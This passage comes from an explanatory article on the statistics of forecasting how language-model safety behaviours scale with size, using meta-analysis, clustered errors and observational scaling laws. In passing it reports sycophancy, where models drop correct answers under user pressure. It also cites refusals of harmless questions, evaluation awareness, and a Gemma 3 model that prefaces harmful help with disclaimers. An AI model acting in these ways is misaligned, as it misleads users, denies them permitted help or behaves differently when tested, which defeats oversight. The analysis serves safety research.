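| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 |

Romanou and colleagues left out Tiny Aya, whose four models are all the same size and so can't be used to estimate a slope. Some of their families span more than one release. "Gemma", for instance, combines the original 7B model with several sizes of Gemma 3, so its slope may reflect improvements between releases as well as differences in size.

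For a safety behaviour, the regression needs a few changes. Size should enter twice, as in the within-between version, because this template has a single size term and can blend the two slopes. Each release should count as a separate family. Each model also needs its own random intercept, or thousands of answers from one model will look like thousands of independent pieces of evidence about size. For flip rates in base and instruction-tuned models, the line becomes:

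`flip ~ size_within * tuned + size_family + (1 + size_within | family) + (1 | model) + (1 | question)`

Here `size_within` is a model's log size minus its family's average, `size_family` is that average, and `tuned` is 1 for instruction-tuned models and 0 for base models. The coefficient on `size_within` is the average slope for base models, and adding the interaction coefficient gives the average slope for tuned models. To estimate the slope for its own family, a developer would then add that family's random slope. If the family has only two sizes, that estimate will depend mostly on the other developers' models.

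## How should trends from separate families be combined?

When one team has tested every model, it can fit all the families in a single mixed regression, as Romanou and colleagues did. Often, though, different teams test different families, and each may publish only a slope and a margin of error. Meta-analysis is the standard way to combine such results. Medical researchers use it to average the findings of separate trials and to measure how much those findings differ. For a developer forecasting its own trend, the variation between families can matter more than the average.

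### Averaging five slopes

*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, describes a two-stage process. First, the analyst summarises every study in the same way. For model families, that means fitting a line to each family's results and recording the slope b_f and the slope's standard error SE_f. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the slopes.

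Here are five invented families. Each slope is the change in the logit of the flip rate per tenfold increase in size.

| Family | Slope | Standard error | Weight if true slopes are equal | Weight if they vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.15 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.12 | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | +0.10 | 0.15 | 16% | 19% |
| 5 | −0.45 | 0.20 | 9% | 15% |

If all five families shared one true slope, their estimates would differ only through sampling error. The most precise average would then use the weights w_f = 1/SE_f²:

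m₀ = Σ w_f b_f / Σ w_f = −0.25.

Medical statisticians often call this a fixed-effect average. The name is confusing because fixed effects in a regression let families differ, while this average assumes that they don't. "Common-effect average" is clearer.

A statistic called Cochran's Q measures how badly the slopes fit that assumption:

Q = Σ w_f (b_f − m₀)².

If k families share one slope, Q averages k − 1, which is 4 here. The five slopes give a Q of 13.7, and sampling error alone would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time. The test has little power when there are few families, so a low Q would not have shown that the slopes agree.

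The excess of Q over k − 1 leads to an estimate of the heterogeneity τ², the variance of the true slopes:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ w_f − Σ w_f² / Σ w_f) = 9.7 / 214.9 = 0.045.

The standard deviation τ is therefore about 0.21, nearly as large as the average slope. This simple estimator comes from DerSimonian and Laird. Restricted maximum likelihood, now the default in Cochrane's software, gives 0.052.

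Higgins and Thompson introduced a related measure, I², in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002). It is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences and not from sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 71%.

I² does not show how much the slopes vary in absolute terms. If every standard error were half as large, the same five slopes would give an I² of 93%. Deeks and colleagues say that values between 50% and 90% may represent substantial heterogeneity, but they warn against simple cut-offs, especially with few studies. *Beta-Meta*, a program that combines regression slopes from genetic studies, uses a cut-off of 50% to choose between the common-effect average and one that allows for heterogeneity. For language models, the average that allows for heterogeneity seems the better choice, since there is little reason to expect identical slopes from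 different recipes.

The average that allows for heterogeneity is the random-effects mean. It adds τ² to each family's sampling variance, so the weights become

w*_f = 1 / (SE_f² + τ²).

These weights are more even, because measuring one family very precisely reveals little about the others. The mean m is −0.26, with a standard error of 1/√(Σ w*_f) = 0.115.

### Intervals for the average and for a new family

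An analyst could report any of these 95% intervals:

| Interval | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, for the average slope | m ± 1.96 SE(m) | −0.48 to −0.04 |
| Hartung-Knapp, for the average slope | m ± 2.78 SE_HK(m) | −0.60 to 0.08 |
| Prediction, for a new family's slope | m ± 3.18 √(τ² + SE(m)²) | −1.03 to 0.51 |

The normal and Hartung-Knapp intervals both concern the average slope over recipes like these five. The normal interval treats τ² as known, which makes it too narrow when there are few families. Hartung and Knapp instead calculate the standard error from the observed scatter,

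SE_HK(m)² = Σ w*_f (b_f − m)² / ((k − 1) Σ w*_f),

and take the multiplier from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Deeks and colleagues prefer this method in a similar example with five studies. It leaves some doubt about whether flip rates fall with size even on average. With only two families the multiplier would be 12.7, and the interval would usually be too wide to be useful.

A developer with an untested family needs the prediction interval. Suppose the family's 10B model flips 20% of the time. At the average slope, its 100B model would flip 16% of the time, but at the ends of the interval the rate would be 8% or 29%. Under the assumptions behind this interval, the chance that the new family's flip rate rises with size is about 18%. For a family already in the data, partial pooling is better. It changes family 4's slope from +0.10 to about −0.02.

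Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) proposed this prediction interval in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* because an average can hide wide variation between studies. They took eight medical trials that agreed with one another and invented 80 studies with widely scattered results but exactly the same mean and standard error. A reader who saw only the mean and its interval could not tell the two sets apart. More families would narrow the interval for the average slope towards zero width, but the prediction interval would remain at least as wide as the real spread of slopes.

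The prediction interval depends on a rather uncertain estimate of τ². In this example, one standard method gives a 95% interval for τ² from about 0.005 to 0.61, and removing either family 1 or family 4 would cut the estimate to about 0.025. The multiplier of 3.18 comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes as an ad hoc allowance for this uncertainty. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1, which narrows the prediction interval to −0.93 to 0.41.

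*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the original prediction interval misses its 95% coverage target when there are few studies. A bootstrap method came close to 95% on average with as few as three studies, but most intervals covered nearly all of the true effects while some covered far fewer. There is therefore no guarantee that a single published interval will contain 95% of future families.

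Like partial pooling, the prediction interval assumes that we have no reason in advance to expect any particular family's slope to be unusual. Higgins and colleagues call such effects exchangeable, and they treat exchangeability as a judgement because the studies were not drawn at random from a larger population. Model families are not a random sample either, since their developers chose their recipes and often borrowed from one another.

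### Behaviours that move in opposite directions

In real families, trends can run in different directions even on the same test. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measured how often 24 models gave unsafe answers to newly generated harmful requests. In Gemma 3, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% at 1B to 14.5% at 27B. In the dense Qwen 3.5 models, it stayed near 1% between 4B and 27B, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it fell from 2.9% at 20B to 0.6% at 120B.

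The rise in Gemma 3 is about 0.74 logits per tenfold increase in size. Its standard error is less than 0.1 if the analyst counts only sampling error in the prompts, but 0.18 if it is estimated from the scatter of the four models around their line. Using the smaller figure in a common-effect average would give Gemma 3 at least four times as much weight. The larger figure is more appropriate for a claim about size, although an estimate of scatter from four models is rough.

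Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the 27B model often began with an ethical disclaimer but then supplied the harmful content. The exact size of the rise is somewhat uncertain, because an appendix comparing two automatic judges lists the 27B model as 13.5% safe, while the figure elsewhere in the paper is 85.5%.

They also tested the same models for other failures:

| Gemma 3 | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
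|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 53.6% | 25.8% | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Leaks of personal data | 70.2% | 76.1% | 62.5% | 74.6% |

Unsafe answers rose with model size, wrong answers fell steeply and leaks showed no clear trend. Refusals of harmless questions also fell, which suggests that part of the rise in unsafe answers may come from larger models refusing less in general.

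Another recent study, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion phrased in 21 ways. Larger models less often abandoned a correct answer when the user supported a wrong one, with most of the improvement between 1B and 10B parameters. But they were no better at correcting their own wrong answers when the user suggested another wrong one, so even closely related measures of sycophancy can have different trends.

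Averaging the slopes for unsafe answers and sycophancy into one "safety trend" would be a mistake. The two behaviours harm people in different ways, so a fall in one does not compensate for a rise in the other. Greater capability could also reduce sycophancy while increasing unsafe answers, because a model that knows more may hold on to correct answers more firmly and also give more useful help with a harmful request. The average slope could then be near zero even though size strongly affects both behaviours.

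Averaging trends for different behaviours can be misleading. In Gemma 3, unsafe answers rose by about 7 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, while wrong factual answers fell by about 27. The average suggests that failures fall by 10 points, although the unsafe rate more than doubled between 1B and 27B. Heterogeneity statistics would also be misleading, because τ² would combine differences between behaviours with differences between families, and the resulting prediction interval would describe neither behaviour.

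Safety tests can cancel each other out when they are averaged. Deniz and colleagues compared their new ranking of models with one from an existing leaderboard that averages nine safety tests, and found the two were unrelated (rank correlation −0.016). Seven of the nine tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, and the average of those seven correlated with the new ranking at 0.67. The other two measured whether answers contained harmful language, and they tended to rank the models the opposite way.

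An analyst should run a separate meta-analysis for each behaviour, using one definition and one scale. The scale matters because families with similar slopes in logits can have different slopes in percentage points. Deeks and colleagues report that relative measures such as odds ratios vary less between medical studies, on average, than absolute differences do. This is a reason to start with logits, though they may not suit every model behaviour.

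### Explaining the differences with recipe features

Once slopes clearly differ, the analyst can look for features of the recipes that predict them. Meta-regression does this by fitting

b_f = γ₀ + γ₁ z_f + u_f + e_f,

where z_f is a feature of the family, called a moderator, such as whether its post-training used human preferences. The coefficient γ₁ is the difference in slope associated with one unit of that feature. The term e_f is sampling error, and u_f is the heterogeneity that the moderator leaves unexplained. More precisely measured families get more weight, as in the random-effects mean.

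A feature can affect how often models fail without affecting how the failure rate changes with size. Deeks and colleagues draw the same distinction in medicine. Smoking predicts early death, for example, but doesn't necessarily change how well a particular drug works. Similarly, a certain kind of post-training might lower flip rates by the same number of logits at every size. Knowing whether a family had that training would then help predict its intercept but not its slope.

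The number of families is the main limit. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and cite the usual rule of ten studies for each moderator. By that rule, even the 21 open families that Ruan and colleagues assembled would support only two moderators, however many models they contain or questions those models are tested on. The rule is rough, and ten families per moderator may be too few if almost all the families share a feature.

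With so few families, a moderator can seem to explain the differences between slopes purely by chance. In the five-slope example, if families 3 and 4 share a feature that the others lack, adding it as a moderator cuts τ² from 0.045 to about 0.006. But five families can be split into two groups in only 15 ways, and a developer's technical report may describe dozens of features, so some feature will probably fit by chance. Analysts should choose one or two moderators before seeing the slopes, and have a reason for each.

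There is a good reason to include average model size as a moderator. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the models' resistance to pressure improved mostly between 1B and 10B and then levelled off. The Gemma 4 models they tested range from 12B to 31B, and the Ministral 3 models from 3B to 14B. Even if both families followed exactly the same curve, a straight line would be steeper for Ministral 3, and this heterogeneity in slopes would come only from the developers' choice of sizes.

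### What 92 models can show

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, studied a larger and more varied sample of 92 base models with 11M to 110B parameters. They recorded each model's architecture and training data, then used decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Where developers hadn't fully described the training data, the researchers had the models generate thousands of texts without a prompt and classified them. For models with known data, the share of web-like text in the generated text correlated at 0.92 with the share of web pages in the training data.

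Adding these features to parameter and token counts reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The benchmark closest to a safety behaviour was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 3.7 percentage points. A simple logarithmic trend in parameters and tokens reduced this only to 3.4, decision trees using the same two numbers reduced it to 2.75, and adding recipe features to the trees reduced it to 2.3. The simple trend was a much better guide to scientific knowledge than to truthfulness. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, it reduced the error from 13.2 points to 4.9.

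The results also suggested that models producing more web-like text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, and that 15–25% code in the training data balanced programming against language tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained 460M-parameter models on different data mixtures, and the results mostly matched these predictions. However, one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web data than with 30%.

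They predicted scores rather than slopes, which is the main limitation for forecasting a trend. Their results show that recipe features help predict how well a model performs at a given size, but not whether a developer who uses more web data should expect truthfulness to change faster or slower with size. The predictions also work best within the range of sizes already in the data, because decision trees do not extrapolate a trend.

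### Ecological bias

Combining slopes estimated within families avoids the reversals of Simpson's paradox. Meta-regression, which relates those slopes to features of the families, reintroduces a similar problem because it compares different families. Even if a feature correlates with the slope across families, changing that feature in one family may not change its slope as the correlation predicts. Epidemiologists call the resulting error ecological bias.

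Deeks and colleagues use age as an example. A treatment may work much better for younger patients in every trial, but if the average age is similar across trials, comparing trial averages will show no relation between age and the treatment's effect. The relation across trials can even be the reverse of the one within them.

An invented example with safety training shows how this could happen to model families:

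| Developer | Units of safety training | Slope without the training | Slope with the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Y | 2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Z | 3 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Suppose each unit of safety training lowers the slope of failure rate against scale by 0.2 for every developer. The developers whose failure rates rose fastest responded with the most training, but it only partly solved their problem. In this example, a meta-regression on the released models would show a slope 0.2 higher for each extra unit of training. A developer who mistook that coefficient for the effect of training would cut its safety training and make its trend worse.

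Adding more families would make the estimate of the misleading coefficient more precise but would not correct it. To find the effect of the training, a developer would need to vary it within a family while holding the rest of the recipe fixed, as Liu and colleagues did with data mixtures at a single size. To support a claim about slopes, the developer would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes.

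### Trends that nobody reports

A meta-analysis can include only the slopes that researchers make available. If they publish striking trends and leave flat ones unpublished, the average will be too steep. If only the statistically significant slopes in the five-family example were published, families 3 and 4 would drop out, the random-effects mean would move from −0.26 to −0.42, and I² would fall from 71% to 30%. The trend would look stronger than it really is, and the families would seem to agree much more than they really do.

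Selection can also happen within a study, when researchers choose which families, behaviours or model sizes to emphasise. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis of evaluation awareness after seeing that it didn't fit. Deniz and colleagues highlight the rise in unsafe answers in Gemma 3, but they publish the rates for Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS too, which didn't rise. Including only the highlighted result in a meta-analysis would introduce a bias that using the full table avoids.

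Statistical corrections can solve only part of the problem. One approach is to check whether less precise studies report larger effects, as they would if noisy results were published only when they looked impressive. The analyst regresses the effects on their standard errors and estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. Liu and colleagues applied a version of this to the effects of architectural features, using about six benchmarks per feature, and the corrected effects were small. As they point out, the method cannot account for designs that developers never trained or reported.

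With five families, a correction for selective reporting would be little more than a guess. It could also wrongly correct for a real pattern, because families with a narrow range of sizes have less precise slopes and may lie on a steeper part of a curve. Researchers can do more about selective reporting by listing the families, sizes and behaviours before testing, then publishing the failure rate for every model, including those in families with no trend.

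## How many independent observations does a set of models contain?

A plot of fifty models may contain fewer than fifty independent observations, because many of the models may be close relatives. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. About 60% were fine-tunes, made by training an existing model further, or merges, which combine the parameters of several models. More than 140 came from Qwen 2.5 7B. These all have the same number of parameters, so they only help estimate one point in a trend with size more precisely. Treating such relatives as independent observations is called pseudo-replication.

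### The design effect

Suppose a study covers n models in families of m, and the failure rates of two models from the same family have a correlation of r. When we average all the failure rates, each model's deviation partly repeats those of its m − 1 siblings. This multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r, the design effect. The number of independent models that would give an equally precise average is therefore

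n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If 50 models come from 5 families of 10, and results for models in the same family have a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of independent observations is 50/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 50/6.4, or about 7.8. Testing 100 models in each family would raise it to only about 8.3.

A slope is different, because a comparison within a family cancels whatever level the family shares. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the corresponding factor for regression slopes, which economists call the Moulton factor. For families of equal size it works out as

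1 + (mL − 1)r,

where L is again the share of the variance in log size that lies between families. For the same 50 models:

| L | Factor | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every family has the same sizes) | 0.4 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 23 |
| 1 (each family has only one size) | 6.4 | 7.8 |

If every family has the same sizes, the 50 models give a more precise slope than 50 unrelated models would, because 60% of the variance cancels. The factor concerns only precision and does not correct for confounding between size and recipe.

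This result depends on all families having the same slope. If slopes vary, the precision of the average slope depends mostly on the number of families. In the earlier example with six families, the average slope had a standard error of 2.4 points. Testing four times as many models in each family would reduce that to 2.1, while testing twice as many families would reduce it to 1.7. The benefit that De Marez and colleagues found from instruction tuning became uncertain for a similar reason when they resampled models instead of questions.

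### Clustered standard errors

An analyst rarely knows r, and it may differ between families. Clustered standard errors avoid the need to specify it. For a pooled line through n models in k families, let x be a model's log size minus the overall average and e its distance from the line. Then

SE² = c × Σ_f (Σ x e)² / (Σ x²)²,

where the inner sum in the numerator runs over the models in family f. The correction c is k(n − 1)/((k − 1)(n − 2)). The ordinary formula treats each model's error separately, while this one adds up the products x e within a family before squaring, so errors that push the slope the same way count in full.

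Clustering by family assumes that there are many families and that they are independent. With only the three families D, E and F, the pooled slope of +11.8 points has an ordinary standard error of 6.7 but a clustered one of 3.3. The clustered error is too small because the pooled line was fitted to these same three families, so the residuals understate how much families vary.

Leaving out one family at a time gives a more honest answer. The pooled slope is 5 without D, 14 without E and 5 without F. The jackknife turns these slopes into a standard error:

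SE² = ((k − 1)/k) × Σ_f (slope without f − full slope)².

This gives a standard error of 8.1. With the t-distribution multiplier of 4.3 for three families, the 95% interval runs from about −23 to +47, which shows how little three families can establish.

No minimum number of families guarantees reliable standard errors. MacKinnon and colleagues write that the usual clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. They become unreliable when a few clusters dominate, as Gemma 3 did in the evaluation-awareness data, or when only a few clusters have the feature under study. If just one family used distillation, the standard error for the effect of distillation could easily be too small by a factor of five.

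*Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites Hansen's result that the jackknife variance is never biased downward, whatever the correlation within clusters. But MacKinnon and colleagues report that tests based on the jackknife still produce too many false positives when very few clusters have the feature.

Another remedy is the bootstrap, which has two main versions for clustered data:

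- The pairs cluster bootstrap draws whole families at random, with replacement, and refits the line each time. With D, E and F, one draw in nine picks the same family three times and gives that family's own slope of −10, so the results are erratic.
- The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every family and its sizes. It fits a line under the hypothesis that size has no effect, multiplies all of a family's residuals by either +1 or −1 at random, and checks how often the resulting data produce a trend as strong as the real one.

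MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for linear regressions. With five families, there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the p-values are very coarse. A variant with six possible multipliers allows 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations.

Clustering is still necessary when each family has its own intercept, because the intercept removes the dependence between models in the same family only if the shared influence affects them all equally. If a developer's preference data changes its large models more than its small ones, some dependence remains.

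### Are the developers independent?

The analyst also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 are separate families from one developer, so they could be treated as two clusters or one. Clustering too finely makes trends look more certain than they are, while clustering too coarsely leaves few clusters and wide intervals. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of using whichever level gives the largest standard error. Clustering by developer is worth trying, since Hardy and colleagues attributed slightly more of the variation in leaderboard slopes to contributors than to architectures.

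Even models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models, having the same developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and having the same architecture with 7.6 points more. Llama 3.2 90B, which contains a Llama 3.1 text model, gave the same wrong answer as Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more, which suggests that frontier models may be less independent than the small open ones that most studies use.

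*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It would be wrong to use these figures as r in the design effect, because they describe errors across questions, and an event that surprises everyone produces the same error in three unrelated forecasters. Shared web data and similar post-training are also plausible causes of the correlations.

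An influence shared by every developer can't cause differences between model families, so clustered standard errors don't account for it. This is harmless when forecasting another model built in much the same way. It matters more when a developer's methods depart from common practice, because all the evidence then comes from models built differently.

### Independent contrasts

Biologists face the same problem when they compare related species. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) describes a hypothetical set of 40 species that fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. Within each group, two traits such as body size and brain size are unrelated. But the groups differ in both traits, so a regression on all 40 species finds a significant trend. Felsenstein estimates that the data contain closer to 3 independent points than 40. Choosing species at random doesn't help,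 because the sample still comes from two groups.

Felsenstein's solution is to analyse the differences between neighbouring branches of the species' family tree instead of the species themselves. Evolution on separate branches is independent, so these differences, called contrasts, are independent too. The method also needs a model of how traits change. Felsenstein used Brownian motion, in which a trait drifts at random and the variance of the change is proportional to branch length.

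Four invented models illustrate the method. J and K share one recipe, L and M share another, and both recipes descend from the same earlier recipe. Each branch from the earlier recipe to one of these two has length 1.5, and each branch from there to a model has length 1.

| Model | Size | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1B | 20% |
| K | 10B | 10% |
| L | 10B | 50% |
| M | 100B | 40% |

1. Subtract neighbours. K is one unit of log size above J and fails 10 points less often. M differs from L in the same way. Each contrast has a variance proportional to the total length of its two branches, 1 + 1 = 2.
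2. Replace each pair with its average. J and K become a single point at log size 0.5 with a failure rate of 15%, and L and M become one at 1.5 with 45%. If a pair's branches differed in length, the shorter one would get more weight.
3. Lengthen the branch leading to each average by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the branches just removed. Here that adds 0.5, giving 2. The extra length allows for the fact that the average only estimates the ancestor.
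4. Subtract the averages. The contrast is one unit of log size and +30 points, with a variance of 2 + 2 = 4.
5. Divide every contrast by the square root of its variance. The results, for size and failure rate, are (0.71, −7.1) twice and (0.5, 15) once.

Four models yield three contrasts. The direction of each subtraction is arbitrary, so the regression line has to pass through the origin. Its slope is

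Σxy / Σx² = (−5 − 5 + 7.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = −2.

An ordinary regression on the four models gives +10, and the slope within each pair is −10. So the contrasts correct the overcounting but don't fully separate size from recipe, because the last contrast compares two recipes. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, showed that independent contrasts are functionally identical to generalized least squares, a regression that takes the correlations between observations as given. For a tree like this one, this is equivalent to a regression with random family intercepts, so the −2 is the same kind of blend as before. A developer that wants to know how its own models scale should use only the contrasts within recipes.

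Step 5 is easy to get wrong. LibreTexts' *Estimating Rates using Independent Contrasts* correctly describes dividing by the standard deviation, but the formula in its summary box divides by the variance. It also notes that the raw differences are independent under any model of evolution in which branches evolve independently, but that standardising them assumes Brownian motion.

That assumption is hard to defend for language models, and there is no agreed way to measure the length of a branch between two recipes. Felsenstein's fallback method assumes much less. It compares pairs of close relatives, with no ancestry shared between pairs, and counts how often the two traits change in the same direction. For models, that means comparing a small and a large member of each family. If size had no effect, six families would all change in the same direction 3% of the time, and five families would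 do so 6% of the time. Six is therefore the smallest number of families that can pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and all six must agree.

### How language families changed the answer

Human languages provide a parallel with much more data. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) examines whether languages with more speakers have more distinct speech sounds. Treating 1,182 languages as independent gives a correlation of 0.39, with a narrow interval well above zero. When Jäger modelled language families, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. Adding a full family tree left the between-family correlation at 0.58 and changed the within-family correlation to −0.04, with an interval that included zero. Jäger concludes that some third factor, probably related to geography and history, produces the pattern across families.

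Some correlations remain after allowing for ancestry. Jäger also tested whether languages that favour prefixes tend to put words like "in" and "with" before the noun. Treating 422 languages as independent gave a correlation of 0.79. With families in the model, the correlation between families was 0.71, but the correlation within families was too uncertain to interpret. The full tree gave a within-family correlation of 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. A tree can use information that a simple grouping loses, because it separates close relatives, such as Spanish and Portuguese, from distant ones, such as Spanish and Greek.

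### Predicting a model from its relatives

Ancestry can also help with prediction. Tamura and colleagues tried to predict how well new models would do on six capability benchmarks. Their method gives each model and each question a list of numbers, estimates the chance of a correct answer from the product of the two lists, and adds a penalty when a model's numbers differ greatly from those of its parents or offspring. The comparison method was a neural network that used architecture, parameter count and whether a model was a fine-tune or a merge. These are the correlations between predicted and actual performance:

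| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B descendants | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of known relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network without ancestry | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The Qwen result comes from only 18 test models, all of them related, so the result for all 200 test models is more convincing. The methods also differ in more than their use of ancestry. Tamura and colleagues report gains of up to 7–10 percentage points over similar methods without the penalty, which is probably a better guide to what ancestry itself adds. The plain average of relatives is also informative because it uses only ancestry and still did twice as well as the neural network on the full set.

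The average of relatives' scores had a correlation of only 0.175 with the Qwen descendants' actual scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, compared with 0.612 on a test of multistep reasoning. Fine-tuning apparently changes instruction-following a great deal. If it changes refusal and sycophancy as easily, related models may be less similar on these behaviours than on reasoning, and r would be lower.

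### Where the tree breaks down

A branching tree can't represent a merge, because a merge has several parents. Merges made up 28% of the models that Tamura and colleagues used for training. Distillation creates a similar link between families when one developer trains a model on another's outputs. Languages also borrow from their neighbours, and Jäger notes that family trees leave this borrowing out.

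Parentage is also often unknown. Tamura and colleagues took parentage from model descriptions and merge files on Hugging Face, so a model with no declared parent could be an original or an undisclosed copy. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) instead inferred relationships from the text models produced. They had 111 open and 45 closed models continue short passages of mathematics or code, and compared the first four characters of each continuation. The method recovered the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B. Similarity to other models also predicted benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68.

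The resulting trees don't always show which models descend from which. In biology, common ancestors are usually extinct, but Mistral 7B was tested along with its descendants, and the method placed it beside them at the tip of a branch. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models appeared close together, although none descends from another. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. This grouping may still be useful for statistics, since shared training data can make models' failures similar, as a shared parent model can.

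An analyst therefore doesn't need a tree. Generalized least squares needs only an estimated correlation for each pair of models, and a merged model can have a high correlation with both its parents. The similarity scores used to estimate these correlations should come from prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Felsenstein warned that an argument about how traits are related could become circular if ancestry is inferred from those same traits. Mapping models by their sycophantic answers to study sycophancy would have this problem. Using mathematics prompts avoids it, but similarity on those prompts may be a poor guide to how closely two models' flip rates are related.

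## Can a capability score replace size as the common axis?

Parameter count and training compute are only indirect measures of what a model can do, and the developers of many closed models publish neither figure. The horizontal axis could instead show measured ability, based on each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. If a safety behaviour depended only on that ability, models from every family would fall on one curve, and a developer could use other companies' data to forecast how its own models would behave.

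### How observational scaling laws work

Ruan and colleagues call such a curve an observational scaling law, because it relies on existing models and requires no new training. It has three equations:

logit(E_m) ≈ β·S_m + α

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

B_im ≈ γ_i·S_m

E_m is model m's error rate on the task to forecast, C_m is its training compute, and B_im is its score on benchmark i. S_m is a short list of capability scores, usually three, and the dots stand for weighted sums. The last equation gives the estimate of S_m. Principal component analysis finds the few weighted averages of benchmark scores that preserve most of the differences between models.

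The family subscript f appears only in the second equation, so families may convert compute into capability at different rates. Two models with the same capability should still make the same errors, whatever their family or size.

Suppose the logit of a failure rate falls by 0.4 for each unit of capability in every family. A tenfold increase in compute adds two units of capability in family P and one in family Q, so their slopes against compute are −0.8 and −0.4. A meta-analysis of these slopes would record heterogeneity, although the relationship between capability and failure rate is the same in both families. A developer could use cheap benchmarks on its own small models to measure θ_f, the capability its family gains per tenfold increase in compute. It could then estimate its family's slope against compute by multiplying θ_f by β, the change in the logit per unit of capability, taken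 from other developers' models.

Ruan and colleagues tested the last two equations on 77 base models from 21 families, using eight benchmarks. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three captured about 97%. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, with R² above 0.9. This is weaker evidence of linearity for families with only three sizes, since three evenly spaced points that never fall give an R² of at least 0.75.

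The forecasts are better evidence. The first equation was fitted to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used to predict the performance of 30 larger ones. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, predictions from capability scores had much smaller errors than predictions from compute. The results of weaker models were also used to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. A curve against compute couldn't have included GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used.

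### How the predictions have held up

These results date from 2024, and the models in them are now old. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves that May and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves extrapolated well, but four months is a short period for testing them.

Kearns (2026) ran a later test on different data in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The test used leaderboard results on 19 reasoning tasks and hid one task at a time. Kearns extracted components from the other 18 tasks, related them to hidden-task scores in the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and used that relation to predict hidden-task scores in the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.47 with the components and 3.56 with parameter count. One task inflates both averages, but the components gave lower error than parameter count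 on all 19.

The first component probably captures more than size, though Kearns objects that it is mostly a proxy for size. It predicts much better than size does, which a mere proxy could hardly do, and in a closely related analysis log size accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Kearns's own method, which builds size into the estimate of capability, cut the error to 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A more serious limitation is that the hidden tasks closely resembled the others, and predicting one reasoning task from 18 others is much easier than predicting sycophancy from them.

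The ability that models gain from a given amount of compute also changes over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, new models kept scoring above the old curve. Observational scaling laws can accommodate this because they give each new family its own rate of converting compute into ability, whereas a curve that relates compute directly to performance has to be refitted.

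### The assumption that a safety forecast needs

For a safety behaviour, the critical claim is that family makes no further difference at equal capability. We can test it by adding a term for family to the first equation:

logit(E_m) ≈ β·S_m + α + δ_f.

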